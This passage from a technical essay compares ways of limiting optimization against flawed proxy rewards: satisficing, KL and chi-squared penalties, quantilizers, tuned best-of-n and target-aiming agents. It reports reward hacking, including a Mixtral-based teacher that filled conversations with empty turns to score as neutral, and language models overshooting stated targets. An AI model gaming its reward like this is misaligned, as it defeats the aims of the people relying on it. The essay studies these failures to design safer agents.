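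In another task, the models had to divide ten units per step between two goals, each with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits but soon gave all ten units at each step to the first goal, which ended with a total of 1,076, compared with 154 for the second. A hint to keep the goals balanced helped a lot, but some runs still failed.

A reward maximizer would have stayed at the target, but these models lowered their own reward with every step past it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose's comparison of them to runaway optimizers is misleading in this respect. A sequence like 10, 15, 20 looks more like a language model continuing a pattern, and they list such self-imitation as one possible cause. They also hypothesize that training gave the models a habit of treating more as better.

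The paper also states that the models neglected the second quantity, while Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write in their post *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that this sometimes happened. "Sometimes" fits the run with the 325 units better, since the other quantity stayed within a few units of its target.

The study gives examples of failures but no overall failure rates, and its models are now far behind the best ones. It does show that telling a system to stop at a target doesn't guarantee that it will stop there, even after it has done so for about 40 steps.

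### A better reward or a weaker optimizer

Critics of satisficing can reply that the problem is the reward, so designers should improve it. In the example with normal errors, halving the errors raises the true value of the chosen option from 2.3 to 2.9 when the agent maximizes. Leaving the errors unchanged and choosing from the top tenth lowers it to 1.2. If the proxy is perfect, choosing from the top tenth yields 1.75 instead of 3.24, a loss of almost half.

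Gao and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Larger proxy models and more training data led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimization. A language model with 6 billion parameters didn't exploit the proxy any more than one with 1.2 billion did. Gao and colleagues caution that neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy, as a more advanced system might.

But improvement gets expensive. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons between answers. They propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

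√(min(ln M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far the optimized model may depart from the original. A designer should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of M. More optimization than that risks exploiting the proxy's errors, and less wastes some of the data.

The formula fitted the best gold reward at each amount of data very well, although for the smallest proxy ln M fitted almost as well as its square root. If the gain is strictly proportional to the square root of ln M, increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to 500,000 raises the gain by only 40%, and doubling the gain would take a trillion comparisons.

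According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on new human feedback as training proceeds slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before. The survey also reports that reward models that reason before giving a score beat simpler ones on validation tests, but often do worse than the simpler ones once a language model optimizes against them.

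The kind of error the designer removes also matters. If every Cauchy error in the 1,000-option example shrinks to a tenth of its size, the proxy becomes very accurate for most options. A random choice from the top tenth yields about 1.5, up from 0.33. The top option still yields only about 0.06, because the largest error is still in the tens. So a proxy that is better in typical cases may help a satisficer a lot but a maximizer hardly at all. To help the maximizer, the designer has to remove the rare, very large errors, which are also the hardest to find by testing.

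The opposite mistake is to treat a real extreme value as an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where a few very large gains and losses can determine much of the result. If the designer limits the reward to a fixed range, all gains above the range count the same, as do all losses below it. The capped rule is less dangerous here because it limits only gains, so the agent would still avoid a ruinous loss. It would also pass up a small chance of an enormous profit, which is sensible if the profit is a mistake in the data but could forgo a lot of money if it is real.

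## Limiting how far an agent departs from a reference policy

A designer who can't find a proxy reward's worst errors may still know a trusted way of acting, such as the ordinary behavior of careful people, that seldom includes the actions those errors affect. The agent can start from this reference policy and depart from it only by a limited amount in pursuit of reward. The designer then has to decide how much departure to allow instead of how much reward is enough.

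### A penalty for departing

Let p₀(x) be the probability that the reference policy chooses action x, and p(x) the probability that the agent does. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ p₀) = sum over x of p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x)).

It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. With only two outcomes, it is the kl in Lai and Robbins's bound. The agent maximizes

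expected reward − (1/β) × KL(p ‖ p₀),

where β is a positive number that the designer sets. To find the best policy, write r(x) for the reward of action x and define

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(βr(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for p₀ and substituting it into the objective gives

(1/β) × (ln Z − KL(p ‖ p*)).

The agent can't change Z, so it does best by choosing p = p*, which makes the last term zero. Under p*, each action's weight is its reference probability times exp(βr).

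Suppose three actions have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy picks each a third of the time. The row for β = 0 shows the limit as β approaches zero.

| β | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.27 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 2.00 | 1.10 |

The reference policy matters as much as the reward. If the reference policy chose the best action only 0.1% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two, the agent would choose the best action only 0.4% of the time at β = 1. If the reference policy never takes an action, the agent never takes it either, whatever its reward.

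### A price or a leash

One interpretation of β comes from research on bounded rationality. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) treat 1/β as the utility an agent loses for each unit of information it processes. An agent acts from habit, which is the reference policy, if this loss is too large for it to process any information, and it maximizes utility if there is no loss.

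Ortega and Braun compare β to the number of balls someone draws from an urn before keeping the highest-numbered one. They prove that the two kinds of choice become nearly identical as β and the number of draws grow together. This result is limited, because both methods then almost always choose the best option. They can still differ at smaller values. For the three actions above, β = 3 gives the best one a probability of 95%, while taking the best of three draws gives it 70%.

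A closer link to satisficing appears in Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. The agent draws an action from the reference policy and accepts it with probability

min(1, exp(β(r(x) − U*))),

where U* is an aspiration level. If it rejects the action, it draws again. When U* equals the highest possible reward, the accepted actions follow p* exactly. The procedure is the search rule with a soft threshold, since an action that falls slightly short still has a good chance. Ortega and colleagues simulated it with a million options whose values ran from 0 to 1 and averaged a third. At β = 10, such an agent inspects about 19 options on average and gets about 0.89, and it would inspect no more if there were a billion.

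Ortega and colleagues require U* to be at least the highest reward, because otherwise the result would no longer be p*. If U* is set lower, all rewards above it count the same, so the agent behaves as if its reward were min(r, U*), as under the capped rule. With U* = 1 and β = 10, it picks the actions with rewards 1 and 2 equally often and almost never picks the other. U* sets the agent's threshold, which sharpens as β grows until the agent becomes an ordinary satisficer that takes the first option to reach U*.

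The other reading of β comes from training language models on human feedback. The reference policy is the model before this stage of training, and the penalty keeps training for a high score from moving the model too far from it. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust the penalty during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. (They write β for the strength of the penalty, which is 1/β here.) *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, so p* is the updated belief.

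The formula is the same under both readings, but they imply different ways of setting β. If the penalty represents the computation needed to process information, β should be higher on a faster computer. If the designer uses the penalty to limit how far the agent departs from the reference policy, β should depend on how much the designer trusts the reward, regardless of the computer's speed.

### Quantilizers

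KL divergence averages over actions, so a policy can have a low divergence and still make one particular action far more likely. A quantilizer limits this for every action separately. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by expected proxy reward.
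2. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability.
3. Draw one of them at random, in the same proportions as the reference policy.

MIRI describes quantilizing as a way to formalize satisficing. The threshold is a percentile instead of a fixed S, so it adapts to what the reference policy can achieve. Picking at random from the top tenth of 1,000 options, as in the example with normal and Cauchy errors, is quantilizing with q = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy.

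The safety guarantee takes two lines to prove. The actions that remain after step 2 have a total reference probability of q, so step 3 divides each one's probability by q. (If an action straddles the cutoff, only part of its probability counts.) All other actions get zero. The agent is therefore never more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy to take any action. If h(x) is the harm from action x, and h is never negative, then

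expected harm = sum of p(x)h(x) ≤ sum of (p₀(x)/q)h(x) = (1/q) × the reference policy's expected harm.

Suppose the reference policy has a 0.1% chance of taking an action that causes 1,000 units of harm, so its expected harm is 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm of at most 10, while a maximizer may cause the full 1,000 if the proxy ranks the harmful action highest. The quantilizer's bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which action is harmful. At q = 0.001, though, the bound rises to 1,000, the same as the maximizer's worst case.

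No other policy with the same limit on each action gets a higher expected proxy reward, because the quantilizer assigns the best actions as much probability as the limit allows before assigning any to worse ones. Best-of-n sampling also meets the limit, with q = 1/n, since an action can be chosen only if it is among the n draws. The best of ten draws from many options averages the 91st percentile of proxy reward, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages the 95th.

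Other limits give much weaker protection. The table shows the worst case under four of them, each set just loose enough to allow any quantilizer with q = 0.1. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (p/p₀ − 1)² under the reference policy, and total variation is the largest difference between the two policies in the probability of any event. KL divergence is in nats, units based on the natural logarithm.

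| Limit on the agent | Highest chance of the harmful action | Highest expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| each action at most 10 times as likely | 1% | 10 |
| χ² at most 9 | 9.6% | 96 |
| KL divergence at most 2.3 nats | 43% | 430 |
| total variation at most 0.9 | 90% | 901 |
| none | 100% | 1,000 |

### Several choices in a row

The quantilizer's bound applies to a single choice. With q = 0.1, each choice can make an action up to 10 times as likely as under the reference policy, so three choices can make a sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely. Suppose harm occurs only if the agent takes three particular steps in a row, and the reference policy takes each step 10% of the time. The reference policy then takes all three 0.1% of the time. If the proxy ranks each of these steps highest, the quantilizer takes all three every time, as a maximizer would, which makes the harm 1,000 times as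 likely.

The agent could instead quantilize once, over whole plans. This restores the factor of 1/q but gives up most of the benefit. Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps, and the reward for each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing from the top tenth at every step raises the total reward by about 175. Choosing from the top tenth of whole plans raises it by only about 17.5, because good and bad steps mostly cancel out in the total.

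*Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* offers a compromise that assumes the harms from different choices are independent. Its algorithm finds the policy in polynomial time, so the computation isn't much harder than ordinary optimization in an MDP. With a constant discount factor, the agent can follow a fixed rule that depends only on its current state. But independence is a strong assumption, and it fails when harm builds up over several steps, as it does in the example.

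### A reference policy that is both safe and competent

A quantilizer's expected harm can be up to 1/q times that of its reference policy. If the reference policy is the behavior of careful people and its expected harm is 50, the bound for q = 0.1 is 500. The reference policy also has to be good at the task. If only one in a million of its actions would solve a problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most once in 100,000 tries. Lowering q to one in a million would let it succeed every time, but would also raise the harm bound to a million times the reference policy's expected harm.

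The guarantee also assumes that the proxy leaves out harms but not benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied what happens otherwise. If the reference policy's unmeasured effects cost k on average, and no action has an unmeasured benefit above c, the quantilizer's unmeasured loss is at most

k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

With k = c = 1 and q = 0.1, this is 19 instead of 10. The extra term is needed because benefits and harms can cancel in the reference policy's average, and the quantilizer may then drop the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. If the unmeasured benefits can be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation of the reference policy has a guarantee.

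Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, players could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers learned to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest on these rewards.

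In all three tasks, the maximizers exploited the reward and the quantilizers did better on the real aim. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theorem applied. Lack of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games. The paper's abstract states that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true only if imitation doesn't count as a baseline.

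### When the reference policy is a learned imitator

For a language model, the reference policy is usually another model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can stay close to this imitator without staying close to the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator's training data don't rule it out, so the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the people. Training the agent on a reward can then make the action much more common.

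Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might explain the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For each program that fits people's behavior, a slightly longer one acts identically until some new event happens and then pursues the reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the longer program's weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the shorter one's. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue the reward for any length of time, with a total KL divergence of about Δ bits. More training data helps only by making the events that remain new more complicated, and their complexity grows extremely slowly.

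Nobody can run such an imitator, and the theorem leaves the constant in Δ unspecified, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and the agent, a version of Mixtral they trained with reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and its total KL divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

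When allowed to diverge from Mixtral by 20 nats, the agent learned to leave its turns empty. The student's turns were then empty too. Each of these counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and empty turns left room for more turns. The agent used much of its 20 nats at the start to establish this pattern. After that, Mixtral also gave a high probability to further empty turns, so continuing the pattern used almost none of the allowance. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral the better teacher 89% of the time. With 10 nats, the agent only partly established the pattern, but GPT-3.5 still chose the original 85% of the time.

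In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the KL divergence per word was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total rather than the average per word. This seems right, but the limit does not seem "fairly tight", as they describe it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 departs from its reference policy by 2.3 nats, which corresponds to a factor of 10, while 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 and 20 nats to a factor of 485 million.

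Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of the data gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help. It asks less often over time. If the true policy of the people it imitates is among the plausible explanations, an agent's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from those people. Limiting divergence from the imitator therefore also limits divergence from the people. However, nobody has found a practical way to build this imitator for a large model.

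### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence punishes large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show that it also yields a guarantee about the true reward. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages under that policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy with chi-squared divergence χ² can raise the average of this error by at most √χ², so

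true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²) / ρ.

With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A proxy gain below 0.6 doesn't guarantee any true gain. The factor √(1 − ρ²) also appears in the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, as the sine of the angle whose cosine is ρ. Both methods need an estimate of how good the proxy is.

Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, while the usual penalty for language models applies only to changes in the choice of action. The difference matters because a self-driving car, for example, can leave the road through a series of very small changes in steering. In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood sugar control, and in training a language model, penalizing changes in the states visited led to higher true reward than penalizing changes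 in actions alone. Results also tended to be less sensitive to the strength of the chi-squared penalty than to that of the KL penalty.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n sampling from a language model gets worse when n is too large. Their alternative applies a chi-squared penalty by accepting or rejecting sampled answers. On grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while their method's accuracy did not fall.

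They also show that no method can fully make up for a bad reward model. If the reference model gives the ideal answer a probability of 1%, and the reward model's typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, every method loses at least 0.25 on some problem. A small average error can hide a large error on a rare answer, which makes rare good answers hard to pick out and rare bad ones dangerous.

### Tuning best-of-n

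A simpler approach keeps best-of-n and looks for the right n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) define the hacking threshold as the point where the true reward stops rising as n grows. Their HedgeTune algorithm finds this threshold from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It also works for soft best-of-n, which picks among the n answers with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy score), and for a version that draws a random number of answers. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, the last version nearly matches p*, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher for the same average proxy reward.

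In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about n = 50, tuned soft selection gave a true reward about 10% higher than taking the highest-scoring answer. With proxies trained on noisy preference data, tuning also reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline after it.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stricter. The theorem is stated for all bounded, non-negative true rewards, but it is false for some of them. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score is between the 70th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n then averages 0.47 at n = 6, 0.29 at n = 25 and 0.63 at n = 100, so there are two turning points. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if the true reward rises and then falls at most once as the proxy score increases. This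 condition is often plausible, but when it fails, a designer who stops at the first peak could miss a higher one.

Later experiments also support some restraint. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds a pessimistic penalty to the scores. With the penalty, accuracy on grade-school math kept improving as n grew, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidates in models that control robots. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Intermediate levels of softness raised this by eight or nine percentage points, but very soft selection removed most of the gain.

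Keeping an agent close to a reference policy can also hold back useful changes. In *iADD* (2026), which trains image generators, a KL penalty reduced exploitation of the reward, but the paper's own method balanced reward and variety better without the penalty.

### Does the dial have a boundary?

An agent with a KL penalty becomes a maximizer only in the limit as β goes to infinity. At every finite β, it gives some probability to every action the reference policy might take. But a quantilizer becomes a maximizer once q is small enough. If the reference policy has three equally likely actions, this happens when q is a third or less.

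A chi-squared penalty also has boundaries, although the designer can vary its strength smoothly. If the agent maximizes expected reward minus (c/2) × χ², the best policy is

p(x) = p₀(x) × max(0, r(x) − λ) / c,

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action with a reward below λ gets no probability at all, so λ works like an aspiration level that the agent's own optimization determines. Above λ, an action's weight grows in proportion to how far it exceeds the level. For the actions with rewards 0, 1 and 2, this gives the following probabilities.

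| c | λ | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The worst action drops out at c = 1, and the agent becomes an exact maximizer at c = 1/3.

Even with a KL penalty, a small change in β can greatly change the agent's behavior when the proxy contains a huge error. If we add a fourth action that the reference policy takes once in a million times and that the proxy wrongly scores at 1,000, the agent takes it about 2% of the time at β = 0.01 and about 99.8% of the time at β = 0.02. The other three actions remain about equally likely relative to each other. The same danger underlies Kwa and colleagues' result that a KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors. Raising the fourth action's probability to 1% adds 10 to the average proxy reward but only 0.08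 nats to the KL divergence. With a chi-squared penalty at c = 1, the agent takes that action only about 0.1% of the time, because the action's weight grows in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially.

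## Agents that aim at a target instead of a maximum

Under a KL or chi-squared penalty, an agent still gains from every extra point of proxy reward, and the penalty only determines how far it will depart from its reference policy to get one. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research wants to remove that gain. Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project that designs agents to make their expected return (the average total reward over a whole task) equal to a set target. If the target is 7, a plan that averages 10 misses it by 3, just as a plan that averages 4 does.

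The quantity can be one where more is not necessarily better, such as the number of apples in a kitchen or the average temperature of the Earth. SatisfIA calls its approach fundamentally different from satisficing, because a satisficer still has an objective where more is better and only stops searching early. But the difference depends on how the designer sets the target. The target can also be an interval, and if its upper end is the highest achievable return, the agent has the same goal as a satisficer under the average rule.

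An exact target is wasteful when more really is better. If the radio had to deliver exactly 60% of its messages on average, it would have to send at least a third of them on the 0.5 channel.

### Mixing two actions

Suppose one action has an expected return of 4 and another has 10. An agent aiming at 7 takes each half the time. In general,

probability of the higher action = (target − lower return) / (higher return − lower return).

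With a target of 5, the agent takes the higher-return action one time in six. If another action returns exactly 7, the agent can take it every time, but it doesn't have to.

This formula limits the damage from some errors in a proxy reward. If the proxy wrongly scores an action at 1,000, a maximizer always takes it. An agent that aims at 7 and mixes this action with the one that returns 4 takes it only 0.3% of the time. If returns are never negative, any agent that averages 7 can get a return of 1,000 or more at most 0.7% of the time, since otherwise its average would be higher. A satisficer that only has to average at least 7 has no such limit. The limit applies only to actions that the proxy greatly overrates, so the agent may still take a harmful action every time if the proxy scores it at 7.

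### Passing the target on

Most tasks take several steps, and the agent has to adjust its target as it goes. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) shows how to do this when the agent has a model of its environment and can plan instead of learning by trial and error.

Suppose the agent aims at 7 and takes an action that leads to state A or state B with equal probability. The table shows the lowest and highest expected returns it can achieve from each state.

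| State | Lowest | Highest | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| Average | 4 | 10 | 7 |

If the agent kept its target of 7 in both states, it would get at most 4 in A and at least 8 in B. The closest it could come would average 6. It therefore needs to know both ends of each range. Before the step, its target is halfway between 4 and 10, so afterwards it aims halfway up the range of whichever state it reaches. In general,

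λ = (target − lowest) / (highest − lowest), using the range of the action it takes, and

new target = lowest + λ × (highest − lowest), using the range of the state it reaches.

An action's lowest return is the average, over the states it may lead to, of the immediate reward plus the lowest return from there, and the same is true of its highest return. Because λ is the same in all of those states, the rewards plus the new targets average out to the old target. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove, by working backward from the last step, that the whole plan's return averages exactly the original target. The proof requires a correct model, a target within the achievable range, and a task in which the agent never returns to an earlier state.

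When an action has a range of possible returns, the agent first assigns that action its own target. This is the current target if it falls within the range, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to it. The agent then picks one action whose target is at or below the current target and another whose target is at or above it, and mixes the two using the formula above.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer illustrate aiming at a target with a household robot that goes out to buy apples. The robot can stay home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which arrives before closing time only two times in three. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. It can meet a target of 2.5 apples on average by staying home with probability 1/6 and otherwise walking and buying one pack. It can also meet the target by taking public transport every time and, if it arrives before closing, aiming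 for 3.75 apples, which means buying a second pack a quarter of the time.

| Plan | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home or walk | 17% | 83% | 0% | 1.1 |
| Take public transport | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.1 |

Both plans average 2.5 apples. Hitting the target only on average is fine because the household shops every week. It eats 21 apples a week, wants to keep five in reserve, and sets each week's target at 26 minus its current stock, so a shortfall one week raises the next week's target.

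### Using the freedom that is left

Usually only one or a few policies achieve the maximum, but many can hit a target below it. A designer can use this freedom to make the agent safer. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proposes several secondary criteria for choosing among the policies that hit the target. One is low variance, which would favor walking over less predictable public transport. Another is closeness to a default policy learned from people, measured by KL divergence.

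A target interval gives the agent more freedom in choosing actions than a single target value. Suppose the action with a return of 4 is safer than the one with a return of 10. With a target of exactly 7, the agent can take the safer action half the time. If any average return from 6 to 8 is acceptable, it can take the safer action two-thirds of the time. The algorithm of Dima and colleagues chooses one action freely, perhaps because it looks safe, and gives it as much probability as the target interval allows. It gives the remaining probability to an action on the other side of the target.

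Dima and colleagues' most unusual criterion is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it malfunctioned or tried to. If the outcome of every action is certain, this is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still available. With ten steps left and two actions per step there are 1,024 sequences, and with five actions there are almost ten million. An agent that prefers low values therefore avoids states that give it many options, which they loosely relate to avoiding power. But the number of possible futures is a poor measure of harm, because a table full of dice adds a lot of disorder while a button that starts a war may add very little.

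In one of the project's toy examples, two simple criteria meant to prevent extreme actions both lead to them, because they consider only one step at a time. An agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. Under the first criterion, it keeps its remaining target near the middle of what it can still achieve. It harvests six apples, the maximum, on each of the first two days, two on the third, and then does nothing. Under the second, it keeps each day's harvest near the middle of the possible amounts, which is zero. It does nothing for four days, harvests two apples on the fifth, and then has to harvest six on each of the last two.

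### Several targets at once

A shopper usually cares about the price as well as the number of apples. Someone might ask for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, at no more than €1 each on average. Dima and colleagues' method lets the designer specify a region of acceptable averages for several quantities, without combining them into a single score.

With one quantity, the agent needs to know the lowest and highest achievable returns. With two, the achievable averages fill a region of a plane that can have many corners, which makes it harder to handle. Dima and colleagues use a triangle inside this region, with the averages of three reference policies as its corners. For d quantities, they need d + 1 reference policies.

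Suppose one policy buys nothing, another buys ten apples for €5, and a third buys ten for €15. An agent that aims for an average of six apples for €5 can give these policies weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. After each step, it applies the same weights to what the three policies would achieve from the new state, much as λ fixes the relative position of a single target. If the target is a region instead of a point, the agent moves a copy of it into the triangle formed by the three new outcomes and shrinks it if it doesn't fit.

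Shrinking the interval can even stop a satisficer from accepting the maximum. Suppose that for the action that leads to A or B, any average from 7 to the maximum of 10 is acceptable. If the agent reaches B, where the maximum is 16, the algorithm gives it an acceptable interval of 12.5 to 15.5, so an agent that began with only a lower limit now also has an upper limit.

The method takes fairly little computation. Given the reference policies, preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states, as ordinary planning does. If the target region is a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the bound on the work at each step is proportional to the number of actions and to the fourth power of the number of quantities. Dima and colleagues have not proved a limit on how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but in experiments with random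 environments, the number of attempts needed to find them seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities.

### Learning to hit a target

The project began with agents that learn from experience. Clément Dumas, an intern under Heitzig, modified Q-learning, which normally updates each estimate using the highest estimate in the next state. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, replaced that highest estimate with

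lowest estimate + λ × (highest estimate − lowest estimate),

where λ is a fixed number from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and at λ = 0 the agent minimizes its return. According to Dumas, another intern proved that the estimates converge for every λ.

However, the designer can't predict the return from λ alone. In a repeated bandit, the return rises linearly with λ. But if the agent must make the better choice twice in a row to earn 20, and otherwise gets nothing, its average return is 20λ². Setting λ = 0.5 then gives 5, instead of the 10 that a linear relationship would give.

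Dumas therefore gave the agent a target and had it pass the target on by rescaling, as in the later planning algorithm. The agent now had to learn its lowest and highest returns along with its ordinary estimates. Dumas compared this with subtracting each reward from the target, which can fail even when the agent knows all the returns. In one example, an agent with a target of 10 receives either 15 or 1 at the first step. After 15 it can't undo the overshoot, and after 1 it collects another 9, so it averages 12.5.

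The agents used deep Q-learning in three test environments. In the first, the agent chose among a bandit's arms for a fixed number of rounds. In the second, a boat on a small grid earned 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and lost 1 point for any other move. In the third, the agent had to cross an empty room and earned a reward only when it reached the far corner.

Subtraction was more stable than rescaling, despite its flaw, because rescaling needs accurate value estimates, while a maximizer only needs to identify the best action. Suppose two actions really return 6 and 10, but the agent estimates 5 and 8. A maximizer still chooses correctly. An agent aiming at 7 takes the higher-return action two-thirds of the time and averages 8.7 instead of 7. Subtraction can partly correct such mistakes, because an agent that has collected too much reward lowers its target for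 the rest of the task.

Dumas also tried having the agent learn the two ends of the range separately before giving it a target. After 100,000 training steps, the agents' choices on the bandit and the boat task had settled, but their estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling did about as well as subtraction on these two tasks. The combined method did poorly in the empty room. Dumas suspected, but didn't test, that the network for low returns was trained mostly on the starting corner, while the network for high returns was trained mostly on the way to the goal.

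Dumas concluded that the agents were promising in bandits but too unstable to replace maximizers. Heitzig's team then turned to planning with a known model. Dima and colleagues were more optimistic about learning, which seemed workable for a single quantity in their preliminary experiments.

### Where maximizing comes back in

A target agent gradually becomes a maximizer as its target approaches the highest achievable return. With returns of 4 and 10, an agent that aims at 9.99 takes the better action 99.8% of the time. If the target is above 10, Dumas's agents always take the action with the highest estimate. They also do this when they underestimate what they can achieve, because a moderate target then seems out of reach. This happened early in training, when the estimates were still low. That is a bad way for a safety method to fail, because the agent maximizes when it knows least about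 its environment.

A planner with a correct model can also end up maximizing. Suppose the target is 5, and the agent mixes an action whose range is 0 to 4 with one whose range is 6 to 10. After the first action it has to maximize for the rest of the task, and after the second it has to minimize. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer acknowledge this and mention the alternative of placing each action's target at the same relative position in its range. That avoids the extremes but makes the result more variable. If the agent can buy one apple a day for two days and aims for one in total, the original method gets exactly one, while the alternative gets none a quarter of the time and two a quarter of the time.

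Both methods also need the highest achievable return, so the agent has to work out the maximizing policy even if it never follows it. A planner may be able to do this by calculation alone, but a learner usually has to try actions close to the maximum to find out how much they return, and trying them may already cause harm. The designer can replace the two extreme policies with more moderate ones, as Heitzig, Dima and Fischer suggest, but then the agent can aim only at targets between the returns of those policies.

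The design does avoid the endless search for a higher chance of success that occurs under the probability rule. Dima and colleagues let the designer require a success probability of at least, say, 95%, and an agent that has reached 95% gains nothing by raising it further. The requirement should be a minimum, not an exact value, because an agent that must succeed exactly 95% of the time and has a plan that works 99% of the time would have to fail on purpose in about 4% of cases.

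The most serious weakness is that the guarantee covers only averages. An agent can average 7 by getting 0 half the time and 14 the other half. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer point out that a very simple target agent, told to restore the preindustrial climate, might choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average temperature. Their algorithm is meant to prefer intermediate actions, but its guarantee doesn't rule out this kind of random choice. The weekly shopper can make up for a bad result later, but the climate agent can't. For tasks like this, the designer also has to limit the variance or the probability of extreme outcomes, and the agent's safety then depends more on those limits than on the target.

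The secondary criteria can also turn the agent back into an optimizer. If it always picks the action with the lowest disordering potential, it is maximizing a flawed measure of safety, with the same problems as maximizing a flawed reward. Dima and colleagues therefore recommend choosing among suitable actions at random, with weights proportional to exp(−β × combined penalty). As with a KL penalty, the designer then has to choose how strongly the agent optimizes, but here β controls optimization for the safety criteria.

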